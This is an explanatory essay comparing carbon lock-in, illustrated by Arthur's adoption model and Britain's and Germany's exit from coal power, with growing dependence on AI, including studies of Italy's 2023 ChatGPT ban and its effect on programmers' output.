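# Carbon lock-in and dependence on AI: how hard each is to reverse

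## What lock-in means, and the claim that AI is being locked in

Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology is so difficult or expensive that its users stay with it even when a better option exists. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why a market can settle on one typewriter keyboard or railway gauge and keep it for generations. In 2000 Gregory Unruh, a researcher at the Instituto de Empresa in Madrid, used the term carbon lock-in for industrial economies' continued dependence on fossil fuels, of which coal-fired electricity is the leading example. Power stations and roads last for decades, laws and professions have grown up around them, and people have arranged their lives on the assumption that fuel will be cheap and always available.

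Some researchers argue that a similar lock-in is happening with artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that write text and computer code on request. Companies, governments, armed forces and private individuals give these systems work that people used to do, and may lose the skills, staff and procedures they would need to take it back. Whether AI could become harder to give up than coal depends a good deal on what "giving up" means in each case.

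### Arthur's two technologies

Lock-in is an extreme form of path dependence, in which earlier choices, including accidental ones, limit later choices or make them easier or harder. The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur. An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody cares which side they use, but everyone does better on the side that most others use. One side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and the remaining drivers adopt it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and once it has won, paying a few drivers to switch would not change the outcome.

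Arthur's drivers face increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Railways are a real example because, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) brought the model to a wide readership. In the model, newcomers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each newcomer weighs that preference against the number of people already using each technology.

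Take the newcomers who prefer B. Let *b* be what B is worth to them on its own, *a* what A is worth, and *s* what they gain from each fellow adopter. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers already using each technology, these newcomers choose A when

*a* + *s* × *n*A > *b* + *s* × *n*B,

which rearranges, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out, to

*n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*) / *s*.

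Suppose users who prefer B value it at 8 and A at 5, and gain 0.1 from each fellow adopter. The threshold is (8 − 5) / 0.1 = 30. When A leads by exactly 30 adopters, these users are indifferent. When it leads by 31, the extra adopters are worth 3.1 to them, which outweighs their preference of 3, so they choose A. Users who already preferred A choose it too, so from then on every newcomer picks A and its lead can only grow.

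Until that point, A's lead changes like a running count of coin tosses, rising by one when someone who prefers A arrives and falling by one when someone who prefers B does. If the people who prefer A have mirror-image tastes (8 for A, 5 for B), there is a matching threshold on the other side, and the two technologies are equally likely to win. The contest always ends, after a little over nine hundred arrivals on average with these numbers, and the random order in which people arrive decides which technology wins.

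The same arithmetic shows why lock-in gets harder to reverse over time. To get B-lovers to choose B again, a government would have to pay each of them slightly more than 0.1 when A leads by 31, more than 7 when A leads by 100, and more than 17 when A leads by 200. One of Arthur's main conclusions is that small taxes and subsidies stop working after the threshold. Arthur also found that lock-in is not inevitable, because the two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption level off.

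Two of the model's simplifications matter a good deal for AI. In the 1983 version, each person chooses a technology once and keeps it for good, so the model explains what newcomers do and includes no switching costs. B also never deteriorates, so it is still worth 8 to the people who like it, however long everyone has neglected it.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

The typewriter keyboard is the textbook example of lock-in. In Arthur's telling, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the typebars would jam less often. Typists learned the QWERTY layout, employers bought machines that had it, and it remained in use long after jamming stopped mattering. Many readers took stories like this to mean that markets regularly get stuck with bad technology.

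Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, objected that such stories conflate three kinds of path dependence. First-degree path dependence is harmless. A boy who parts his hair on the left on a whim, and does so for life, loses nothing by it. Second-degree path dependence is regrettable only in hindsight, because people chose the best option on the information they had and later events showed that another would have served them better. Third-degree path dependence is avoidably inefficient. People took or kept a worse option even though a workable arrangement would have secured a better one that somebody knew about or could have discovered.

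Only the avoidable kind is a market failure, because a market fails when it misses a gain that some feasible arrangement could have captured. A harmless choice leaves no gain to capture. If a choice looks wrong only in hindsight, no arrangement could have done better, because nobody had the necessary knowledge at the time. If switching now would cost more than it brings in, staying put is the right decision.

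Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable lock-in is rare, because a known improvement is also a chance to make money. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A gives the first adopters a higher return but technology B gives a higher return once many have joined, and they recast the technologies as two towns competing for firms. Whoever owns the land in town B can subsidise the first arrivals and recover the money later through higher rents. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if a hundred firms will eventually come, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements and A's owner only 1,450, so B's owner can outbid A's. They argue that patents and copyrights allow the owner of a technology to do the same.

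They also re-examined the popular story that the inferior VHS format beat Sony's Betamax in home video. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its smaller cassette held less tape and at first could record only an hour. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Sony lost its early lead even though this was a market where users gained from compatibility.

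This reply is strong when somebody owns the technology and its buyers bear the consequences of choosing it, but it is weaker for fossil fuels. The people harmed by climate change are mostly not the ones buying or selling a given ton of coal, and many of them have not been born, so the owner of a better technology cannot charge them for its benefits. The criticism also doesn't address how hard a technology is to give up once it has been adopted. That can be extremely hard even if nobody made a mistake in adopting it, and AI could turn out to be an example.

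### How carbon lock-in works

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) tried to explain why firms kept failing to use the energy-saving measures engineers found, even though these would more than pay for themselves. Part of his answer is increasing returns, which he says have four sources: unit costs fall as production grows, producers learn by doing, buyers gain confidence in a product that others have already bought, and networks such as roads become more useful as they spread.

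Unruh argues that institutions grow up around a technology and then help keep it in place. He calls the technology and its supporting firms, laws, professions and agencies a techno-institutional complex. Electricity shows how such a complex can drive its own growth. A regulator approves a new power station, the larger system produces cheaper and more reliable electricity, customers find new uses for it, and demand rises until the regulator approves another station. Similarly, a new road leads to more driving, drivers pay fuel taxes and registration fees, and the government spends the money on more roads.

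People acquire a stake in keeping each loop going. The car gave rise to university departments of highway engineering, a professional society in 1905, an autoworkers' union in 1936, and a highway lobby that included cement makers and brick makers. Banks preferred to lend to firms with a record, which were mostly firms already inside the system. Unruh describes all this in a narrative with simple diagrams and says he attempted no formal model, so his account explains why change is slow but doesn't predict how slow. He doesn't think lock-in is permanent. In lighting, for example, gas replaced whale oil, and electricity later replaced gas.

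Sixteen years later, *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review Unruh co-wrote, divided lock-in into three types.

*Infrastructural and technological lock-in* comes from long-lasting equipment. This includes power stations, as well as pipelines and filling stations, which burn nothing themselves but are worth little without fossil fuel. Street layouts also count because they fix travel distances for a very long time. Long life is only part of the difficulty. Seto and colleagues report an estimate that displacing a coal plant, which can run for more than fifty years, might take a carbon tax of up to $100 a ton, while displacing petrol and diesel vehicles, which wear out much sooner, might take one above $1,000.

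*Institutional lock-in* comes from laws, agencies and political bargains. Unlike the accidents in Arthur's model, it is usually deliberate. Companies that profit from the existing rules use the proceeds to defend them, and what is bad for society as a whole may be good for those companies. Outside shocks can weaken this kind of lock-in, but countries respond to the same shock differently. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France invested heavily in nuclear power, and nuclear's share of its electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. In Britain the share rose only from 12% to 19%.

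*Behavioural lock-in* comes from habits and social norms. Unruh had already given the examples of German drivers, who resisted speed limits on the autobahn, and the United States, which in 1995 repealed the 55-mile-an-hour limit it had introduced to save oil.

According to Seto and colleagues, the three types reinforce one another, so trying to change one can increase resistance in the others. They also point out that lock-in is neither good nor bad in itself. Carbon lock-in is bad because it prolongs carbon emissions. Renewable energy also became locked in when German law guaranteed its investors a market. The new industry lobbied to keep the law, and conventional power companies tried and failed to have it overturned.

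### The claim about AI

Kim, Lee and colleagues borrow the term most directly in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. By AI lock-in they mean that excessive reliance on AI deskills people, leaves them less able to function independently, and makes whole systems vulnerable if the AI becomes unavailable or is compromised. Deskilling here includes both losing a skill through disuse and never acquiring it because a tool does the work.

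Kim and colleagues describe the process at three levels. Individuals let their skills decline, societies come to share the same dependence, and nations risk the failure of infrastructure that cannot run without AI. They say this is already emerging, and that an interruption of AI services or a geopolitical conflict could make it dramatically worse. They work through detailed scenarios and propose precautions for each level, to be put in place before the dependence becomes irreversible. They also think AI safety research has neglected the subject by concentrating on making systems behave as people intend and on regulating effects such as unemployment.

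Arthur's model leaves out the effect of deskilling. Let A be working with AI and B be working without it. In the earlier example, B's value stayed at 8. But if people forget how to do the work, B loses value while nobody is using it. If it falls from 8 to 6, the threshold drops from 30 adopters to (6 − 5) / 0.1 = 10, and lock-in happens much sooner. Past the threshold, every further loss of skill also raises the payment needed to get anyone to switch back to B. How much skills actually decay has to be measured.

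*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger claim, that humans could lose influence slowly, without a sudden takeover by a hostile system. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI has imagined such a takeover.

The economy, culture and the state now serve human interests tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content, and a firm that needs workers has to pay them. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people lose this second, implicit source of influence, and their votes and purchases count for less as well. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff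 did. Trouble in one sphere spreads to the others, because economic power brings political influence and shapes culture, which in turn affect the economy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be effectively irreversible and count it as an existential catastrophe.

Two parts of the argument bear closely on lock-in. The first is competition. A company or state that keeps people in a role after AI can do it more cheaply will tend to fall behind rivals that do not, so even those who dislike the trend have reason to go along with it. The second is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". People and organisations stop spending on human skills because they expect AI to surpass those skills, so the alternative to AI may start to weaken before AI has replaced anyone. *Why do we need social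 singularity?* (2026) is one critique of the argument, and it examines the mechanisms in this scenario and a related one.

Kim and colleagues worry about what happens when the AI stops working. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the AI keeps working, well enough that institutions no longer need the people who might object. Backup staff and regular practice would help a hospital through an outage, but they would do much less for citizens whose government no longer depended on them.

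### Changing supplier and giving up AI

Much confusion about dependence on AI comes from using one word for two kinds of exit. A vendor switch means replacing one company's AI with another's for the same task. A general withdrawal means no longer using AI for the task, or across a whole sector, so that people or older software must do the work. A law firm that moves its contract reviews to another company's model has to rewrite its instructions and check the results again. If it stops using AI altogether, it needs lawyers with the time and ability to read the contracts.

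Easy switching between suppliers therefore shows little about how hard it would be to stop using AI. It may deepen dependence on AI, since a customer who can always find another supplier has less reason to keep people in practice at doing the work without it. Unruh noticed the same distinction in the car industry. The American government was willing to sue General Motors under competition law, but it had no wish to give up the car system and went on building roads and protecting oil supplies.

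The distinction also complicates the comparison with carbon. When a country replaces a coal plant with wind farms, households get the same electricity as before. The mine and the power station face something like a general withdrawal, but the household has only changed supplier, usually without noticing. Unruh considers only this kind of exit, though he mentions in a footnote that people could also use less of the services that energy provides. General withdrawal from AI is closer to using less, except that the work must still get done.

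The difficulty of withdrawing from a technology can be expressed as a withdrawal cost, which is the one-off cost of stopping plus the output lost until the work is done as well as before. Suppose an office used to write 80 reports a week unaided and now writes 100 with AI. When it gives up the AI, its staff are out of practice and write only 60 in the first week. With hiring and retraining, they write two more each week, and after twenty weeks they are back at 100. The office's withdrawal cost is the 420 reports it lost, plus whatever it spent on recruitment and on ending its contracts.

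If the staff had kept their old skills, they would have started at 80 and, improving at the same rate, lost only 110 reports from giving up the tool. They lost the other 310 because they had forgotten how to work without it. Losing any useful tool lowers output, so a fall in output when AI is removed is not enough to show dependence. To measure dependence, we have to compare how well people work after losing AI with how well the same people worked before they had it.

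Fallback capacity would have spared the office those 310 reports. It consists of the people, skills, procedures and equipment that could do the work if AI were unavailable. Maintaining it costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Staff must spend hours practising work that a machine would finish in minutes, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will see those hours as waste.

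## Coal power: how it became entrenched and how Britain gave it up

Britain's last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, began generating in the late 1960s, when coal produced most of the country's electricity. It shut on 30 September 2024. In 2012, coal had still supplied about two-fifths of British electricity. Few countries have so quickly given up a technology that their economy had developed around.

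### How a coal plant becomes hard to close

A coal plant's owner pays for construction years before selling any electricity, and then needs decades of sales to earn the money back. Seto and colleagues divide the plant's life into periods of investment, payback and profit. A plant that closes during payback or profit is a stranded asset, meaning one that loses its value before the end of its planned life. Closing during payback is far worse for the owner, who still has debts but no longer has the income to pay them. An owner who closes later loses only future profits.

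Closing a plant doesn't recover the money spent on building it, so an old plant can stay in use even when a new one would be cheaper overall. Suppose coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour (enough to run a thousand one-kilowatt heaters for an hour), of which $25 pays for construction and $35 for fuel and upkeep. A new wind farm could supply the same electricity for $45, including construction. A country with neither would build the wind farm, but one that already has the coal plant will keep running it, because $35 is less than $45.

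Owners may even keep a plant open while it is losing money. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) models this decision for 850 plants in 32 countries. Every five years, each plant's owner sees a carbon price of 40, 80 or 120 euros a ton and either keeps the plant open or closes it permanently. Since the price may later fall, the owner may gain by waiting. In the model, this uncertainty raises the carbon price needed to make closure worthwhile by about a tenth, even when the average price stays the same.

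A plant then attracts other investment. Ratcliffe was one of several large stations along the Trent, close to the coalfields, with railways to bring the coal and high-voltage lines to carry the power away. Equipment like this is worth little in any other use, a property that Seto and colleagues, borrowing from economics, call asset specificity. By the early 1980s power stations were buying roughly three-quarters of the coal that Britain's state-owned mines produced, so the mines and the stations depended heavily on each other.

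The state owned the generating company as well, and ministers pressed it to buy British coal. This gave the miners' union great power. When miners cut coal supplies in the winter of 1973–74, the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost his majority. Margaret Thatcher's government prepared for the next big strike by stockpiling coal at the power stations. During the strike of 1984–85, which lasted almost a year, the generating company also burned much more oil and was able to maintain the electricity supply.

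Consumers also have a stake, but in electricity rather than coal. Their expectation of cheap, constant power protects coal only while they believe nothing else could provide it, so people with an interest in coal have good reason to encourage that belief. Buschmann and Oels's *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in* recounts how coal's defenders in Germany kept its place in the energy mix by appealing to affordability and energy security.

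### Counting committed emissions

Researchers measure the physical side of this entrenchment with committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal lifetime. For a group of similar power plants, the calculation is

committed emissions = capacity in service × remaining years × hours of use per year × emissions per unit of electricity.

A 1,000-megawatt hard-coal plant that runs at half its capacity on average produces 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.5 = 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year. At Rhoden's emission rate for hard coal, 0.867 tons per megawatt-hour, the plant emits 3.8 million tons a year, or about 95 million tons in total if it has 25 years left.

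The figures for lifetime and use are both guesses about what owners will do. If the plant closes after ten years, its total falls to 38 million tons. If it lasts all 25 years but runs at 19% of capacity, the average Rhoden uses for European hard-coal plants, the total is 36 million. Seto and colleagues cite a calculation for all the world's power plants that is also sensitive to lifetime. It gives 98 billion tons if every plant lasts 20 years, 307 billion if each lasts 40, and 578 billion if each lasts 60. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* tries to reduce the guesswork by using machine learning to predict a retirement age for each coal unit. Earlier work gave every unit the same lifetime.

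Coal use can also fall while capacity grows. In 2025 the world's coal capacity grew by 3.5% while the electricity generated from coal fell by 0.6%, according to IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation*. Most of the divergence came from China and India, where new wind and solar power met almost all the growth in demand.

In *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010), Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first global estimate of how much CO2 existing power plants, vehicles, factories and buildings would go on to emit. The total was 496 billion tons, nearly half of it from power plants. This was somewhat reassuring, because those emissions alone would have kept warming below 1.5 °C, and the greater danger came from equipment not yet built.

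Much of that equipment was built over the next few years, mostly in Asia. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that existing equipment would emit 658 billion tons, and that the power plants then proposed would add another 188 billion if all were built. The emissions expected from existing equipment alone now exceeded what the world could emit and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Estimates for existing equipment ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tons, mainly because nobody knows how long owners will keep it or how heavily they will use it.

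Researchers still rely on totals of about this size. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Bullish Asian gas demand forecasts eroded by renewable surge* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 650 billion tons for 2020 to 2050, and Rhoden's paper of October 2026 gives a figure of over 650 billion. For coal power alone, the IEA's *A steep decline in coal emissions is essential* gives 330 billion tons from about 9,000 plants. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that the world can emit only another 130 billion tons for an even chance of keeping to 1.5 °C. The world emitted about 42 billion tons in 2025. Even after subtracting what the coal plants have emitted since the IEA made its estimate, running them all to a normal age would emit about twice the remaining budget.

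The newest studies cover single industries. *Averting the steel carbon lock-in through strategic green investments* (Bachorz, Dürrwächter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that operating coal-based steel plants commit the world to nearly 40 billion tons of emissions by 2070, and that planned plants would bring this to 58 billion. Much depends on whether owners reline their blast furnaces. A furnace needs a new lining after about twenty years, which costs around a tenth of the plant's original price and lets the plant run for another fifteen or twenty. If owners did not reline their younger furnaces and cancelled the planned ones, the total would fall to 31 billion.

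### Which technologies are hardest to shift?

Committed emissions measure how much carbon dioxide is at stake, but they don't show how hard it would be to close the equipment early. Erickson (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, combined four measures:

- *Equipment lifetime*, since long-lived equipment gives fewer natural occasions to replace it.
- *Over-committed emissions*, the lifetime emissions of new equipment beyond what a path to 2 °C would allow. If a country builds two identical coal plants a year and that path has room for one, it over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions every year.
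- *The financial barrier*, the carbon price at which replacing the equipment early would pay. At that price, running the old equipment costs as much as buying and running its low-carbon substitute.
- *Techno-institutional effects*, the support a technology gets from the firms, laws and habits around it. Erickson approximates these by comparing market shares in 2030 on a high-carbon and a low-carbon path. Coal's shares of 44% and 23% give it a score of 1.9.

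Coal power ranked as the most locked in worldwide. Its plants lasted 45 years on average, and those expected between 2015 and 2030 accounted for 200 of the 270 billion over-committed tons. Gas power ranked second with 25 billion tons, and petrol and diesel cars third with 14 billion.

Although coal was the biggest problem, it was also one of the cheapest to solve. Its financial barrier averaged about $30 a ton, compared with about $20 for gas and over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. The figure for cars, which Seto and colleagues quote, comes from the same calculation. It is high because a car emits little each year relative to the cost of replacing it early. For example, if a car emits two tons a year and replacing it early costs its owner an extra $2,500 a year, each ton avoided costs $1,250.

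The dollar figures come from 2015 forecasts, and wind turbines, solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then. The market-share score is also crude, and Erickson calls it a simple proxy. It does not distinguish a country with a powerful miners' union from one that imports its coal, a difference that mattered a great deal in Britain and Germany.

### Britain, 2012 to 2024

British coal power was declining long before 2012. Coal produced about two-thirds of the country's electricity in 1990, when the government began selling off the power industry, and the private companies soon built gas plants, which were cheap and quick to put up. By 2011 coal's share had fallen to 30%. It jumped to 39% in 2012 because coal was unusually cheap compared with gas, so counting from 2012 makes the later fall look a little steeper than it was.

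European air-quality rules closed the first group of plants. Under a 2001 directive on large combustion plants, owners could either fit equipment to remove sulphur dioxide or run for no more than 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and close by the end of 2015. Owners of about 8 gigawatts of British coal capacity chose to close. Most of their stations dated from the 1960s and 1970s and were too old to justify an expensive upgrade. Kingsnorth in Kent used up its hours by December 2012, three years before the deadline.

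The same rules let other stations stay open longer. Ratcliffe's owners paid to remove sulphur dioxide and, later, nitrogen oxides from its emissions, and it was the last coal station to close.

A carbon price did the most damage to the remaining coal plants. British generators already paid for their emissions under the European Union's trading scheme, but in 2013 the price was only a few euros a ton. That April the British government added a tax of about £5 a ton, and by April 2015 it had raised this to £18. At Rhoden's emission rates, the £18 tax added £15.60 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from hard coal and £6.40 to one from gas. The difference of about £9 was large in a market where a megawatt-hour sold for around £40.

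In 2016 coal's share of generation fell from 22% to 9%, and gas rose from 30% to 42%. Much of the switch was due to the tax, though gas prices were also falling. It could happen within a year because the gas plants already existed and many were running well below capacity. The British tax stayed at £18 from then on, while the European price moved up and down. If Rhoden is right about uncertainty, that stability made the tax somewhat more effective than one would expect from its level.

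The government announced an end date for coal late in its decline. In November 2015 the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, proposed closing the remaining coal plants by 2025, provided that enough new gas capacity could replace them. Ministers later brought the deadline forward to 1 October 2024, and by then coal supplied only about 2% of the country's electricity. The end date therefore cannot explain most of the decline, but it probably discouraged owners from investing to extend their plants' lives, and it gave workers and the grid operator years of notice.

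Government policy was also inconsistent. In December 2014, several coal stations won contracts in Britain's first auction of payments for guaranteed capacity. The World Resources Institute essay *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes capacity markets as one way that established generators protect their position against renewable power.

The table shows what took coal's place, in terawatt-hours rounded to the nearest five, from the British government's energy statistics.

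| Source | 2012 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 145 | 30 | 5 |
| Gas | 100 | 145 | 100 |
| Wind | 20 | 35 | 80 |
| Nuclear | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| All generation | 365 | 340 | 295 |

Britain relied on gas to get rid of coal quickly. Gas made up for more than a third of the coal power lost by 2016, but by 2023 gas generation had fallen back to its 2012 level. By then wind power had grown fourfold, helped by subsidies and later by contracts that guaranteed wind farms a price, and it had replaced much of the extra gas generation. The country was also generating about a fifth less electricity, because appliances had become more efficient, some heavy industry had closed and imports through undersea cables had grown.

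Britain also kept some coal plants as a precaution. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, the government paid the owners of three stations to keep five units on standby through the winter. The grid operator first used them in March 2023 and hardly needed them otherwise. The standby arrangement was possible only because the plants were still standing and still had their crews.

The end of coal power was fairly gentle on the last power-station workers. Ratcliffe had about 170 employees at the end, and many stayed on for the two years of decommissioning. Miners had suffered far more, and much earlier. The state coal company employed well over 150,000 people when the strike of 1984–85 began, and most of those jobs were gone within ten years. The last deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in December 2015 with the loss of about 450 jobs. Many former mining districts still have fewer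 jobs per resident than the rest of the country. By 2012 British power stations were burning mostly imported coal, so relatively few British workers stood to lose from the final stage of the phase-out.

### Germany's slower exit

Germany got about 44% of its electricity from coal in 2012, slightly more than Britain, and a little over a fifth in 2024. A 2020 law requires the last plants to close by 2038. It came with €4.35 billion in compensation for the companies that mine and burn lignite, a soft brown coal, and a government promise of up to €40 billion in aid for the mining regions. In 2022 the energy company RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years early, but in exchange kept two units running longer to save gas.

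Germany was slow to give up coal partly because it closed its nuclear plants first. Buschmann and Oels describe how a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a renewable energy law in 2000 and negotiated an end to nuclear power. A conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last reactors closed in April 2023. For years, much of the new wind and solar power replaced nuclear power, which emitted almost no carbon, while the coal plants kept running. Buschmann and Oels conclude that the decision after Fukushima strengthened coal's position.

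Lignite is also very hard to undercut. Companies dig it from open pits next to the power stations, and Rhoden puts the fuel cost at 2.30 euros per megawatt-hour, against 55 for gas. If electricity sells for 80 euros, a lignite plant has almost 78 left to cover carbon charges and other costs, while a gas plant has 25. Lignite emits nearly three times as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as gas, yet in Rhoden's model the gas plants close first. The reverse happened in Britain in 2016 because gas was much cheaper then and hard coal costs more than lignite.

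Rhoden's results also suggest that recent European carbon prices are already high enough to make closure pay for every type of fossil plant. Many of these plants are still running, some perhaps because they earn payments for guaranteed capacity. The model leaves out these payments and the rise in electricity prices when other plants close, so its closure prices are better read as a guide to how owners think than as a forecast.

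Buschmann and Oels propose adding a fourth type of lock-in to the three that Seto and colleagues describe. They argue that shared ways of talking about energy help to hold technologies, institutions and habits in place. The British case makes it hard to treat language as the main cause, though it clearly matters in politics. Rudd also put energy security first in 2015, but she used it to argue for replacing coal with gas. A likelier explanation for the difference between the two countries is that Germany still had about 20,000 lignite jobs, concentrated in a few regions, while Britain had almost no coal industry left to defend.

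### How far the British example goes

Britain's move away from coal power showed that a country can drop an entrenched technology in about a decade, even one with mines, railways, laws and a powerful union built around it. Substitutes already existed in 2012, when gas plants were half-used and wind turbines were a proven product. Both fed the same grid as coal, so households had nothing new to learn. The three-day week of 1974 is a better guide than the phase-out to what losing coal power without a replacement would have been like.

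It also helped that Britain's plants were old. Most had long since paid back their construction costs, so their owners lost little except future profits by closing them. China and India have much younger plants, and Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* (2026) reports that the two countries now account for 95% of coal plant construction. An owner who closes a ten-year-old plant there may still owe much of what it cost to build.

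The substitute can also become entrenched. WRI gives the example of Ontario, Canada, which gave up coal power in 2014. The province has added over 9,000 megawatts of gas capacity since 2006, much of it expected to last thirty years, and the owners now lobby to keep gas in the province's plans. In our one-plant example, switching to gas would cut annual emissions from 3.8 million tons to about 1.6 million, but over a thirty-year life the new plant would still emit about 47 million tons, half of what the coal plant would have emitted in its remaining 25 years.

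Britain still gets about three-quarters of its energy from fossil fuels, mostly oil and gas. A handful of companies owned its coal stations, and a tax of £18 a ton was enough to change their plans. But tens of millions of cars and home boilers burn much of the oil and gas, and each owner will have to decide when to replace theirs.

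## Sudden losses of access: Italy in 2023 and Anthropic's top models in June 2026

British power companies had years to prepare for the end of coal, but users of AI have sometimes lost access in a single evening. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy after the country's privacy regulator ordered a ban, and it restored the service four weeks later. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the US government's orders, and it restored them on 1 July. Outages lasting a few hours have also become common.

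### What an interruption measures

People are poor judges of how much they rely on AI, which limits what surveys can show. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The participants often underestimated how long a task would take them unaided. One rearranged her schedule and worked overtime. Others accepted lower-quality work or put tasks off until the four days were over.

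These ten people had agreed to the experiment in advance. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. A study that people can opt out of loses the most dependent users, and this problem grows as people become more dependent, since some programmers now decline to work without AI at all. An unannounced loss of access affects all users, including those who would have opted out of a study.

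Studying a ban also avoids a problem with comparing people who use AI and people who don't. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that adopting a tool may go along with skill, motivation or the demands of a project, so adopters might have done better anyway. A ban takes the tool away from all adopters on the same day.

But interruptions show only part of how hard dependence on AI is to reverse. Users who expect the service to return can postpone some of their work, and employers have little reason to hire or retrain staff for a problem that may end within days. Users can also turn to another product, in which case the effects partly reflect how easily they can switch vendors. An interruption also doesn't show how well people worked before they had AI, so it can't separate the effect of lost skills from the effect of losing a useful tool.

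### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT on 28 April 2023 after addressing the authority's concerns. In the meantime, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

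Three studies used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together, to study the ban's effect on programmers. Each compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. For example, if output fell by 10% in Italy and 3% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of seven percentage points.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported results within three weeks of the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They tracked over 8,000 developers and looked mainly at releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 24 in every thousand normally issued a release on a given day. That number was about 12 lower for the first two business days of the ban and back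 to normal over the next three.

This is the most striking result from Italy and also the least reliable. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in each of two groups, and only one of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect. If the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result by luck. They also thought the developers had probably lost the time getting round the ban, in which case the drop would reflect time spent adjusting rather than how much ChatGPT had been contributing.

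A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users and recorded whether each produced anything on a given day. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became more productive. They normally produced something on about 23% of days, and the ban raised this by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes.

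Bonabi and colleagues studied the largest sample, 88,022 users, over the longest period. They added up each person's new projects, changes to code and requests to merge changes, and found that the total fell by 6.4% during the ban. In the first week alone, it fell by 8.7%. For the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% over the four weeks, while the others showed no significant change. They also found weaker evidence that developers took up fewer new programming languages.

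| Study | Compared with | Period after the ban | Measure | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two business days | Any release that day | About half the usual rate |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four business days | Any output that day | No clear change overall; a rise for less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Number of contributions a week | Down 6.4% |

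### Why the Italian estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. A developer who makes eight changes in a day instead of ten is 20% less productive by Bonabi and colleagues' measure, but still counts as active that day under the main measure in the 2024 paper. A release comes after many small jobs, so a delay to one can push the release past a two-day window even if little work is lost.

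Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show output about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth. The fourth week included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday. The study adjusts for public holidays but not for people who also took the Monday off, so I would not read much into the fourth-week drop. The evidence for the first-week drop is better.

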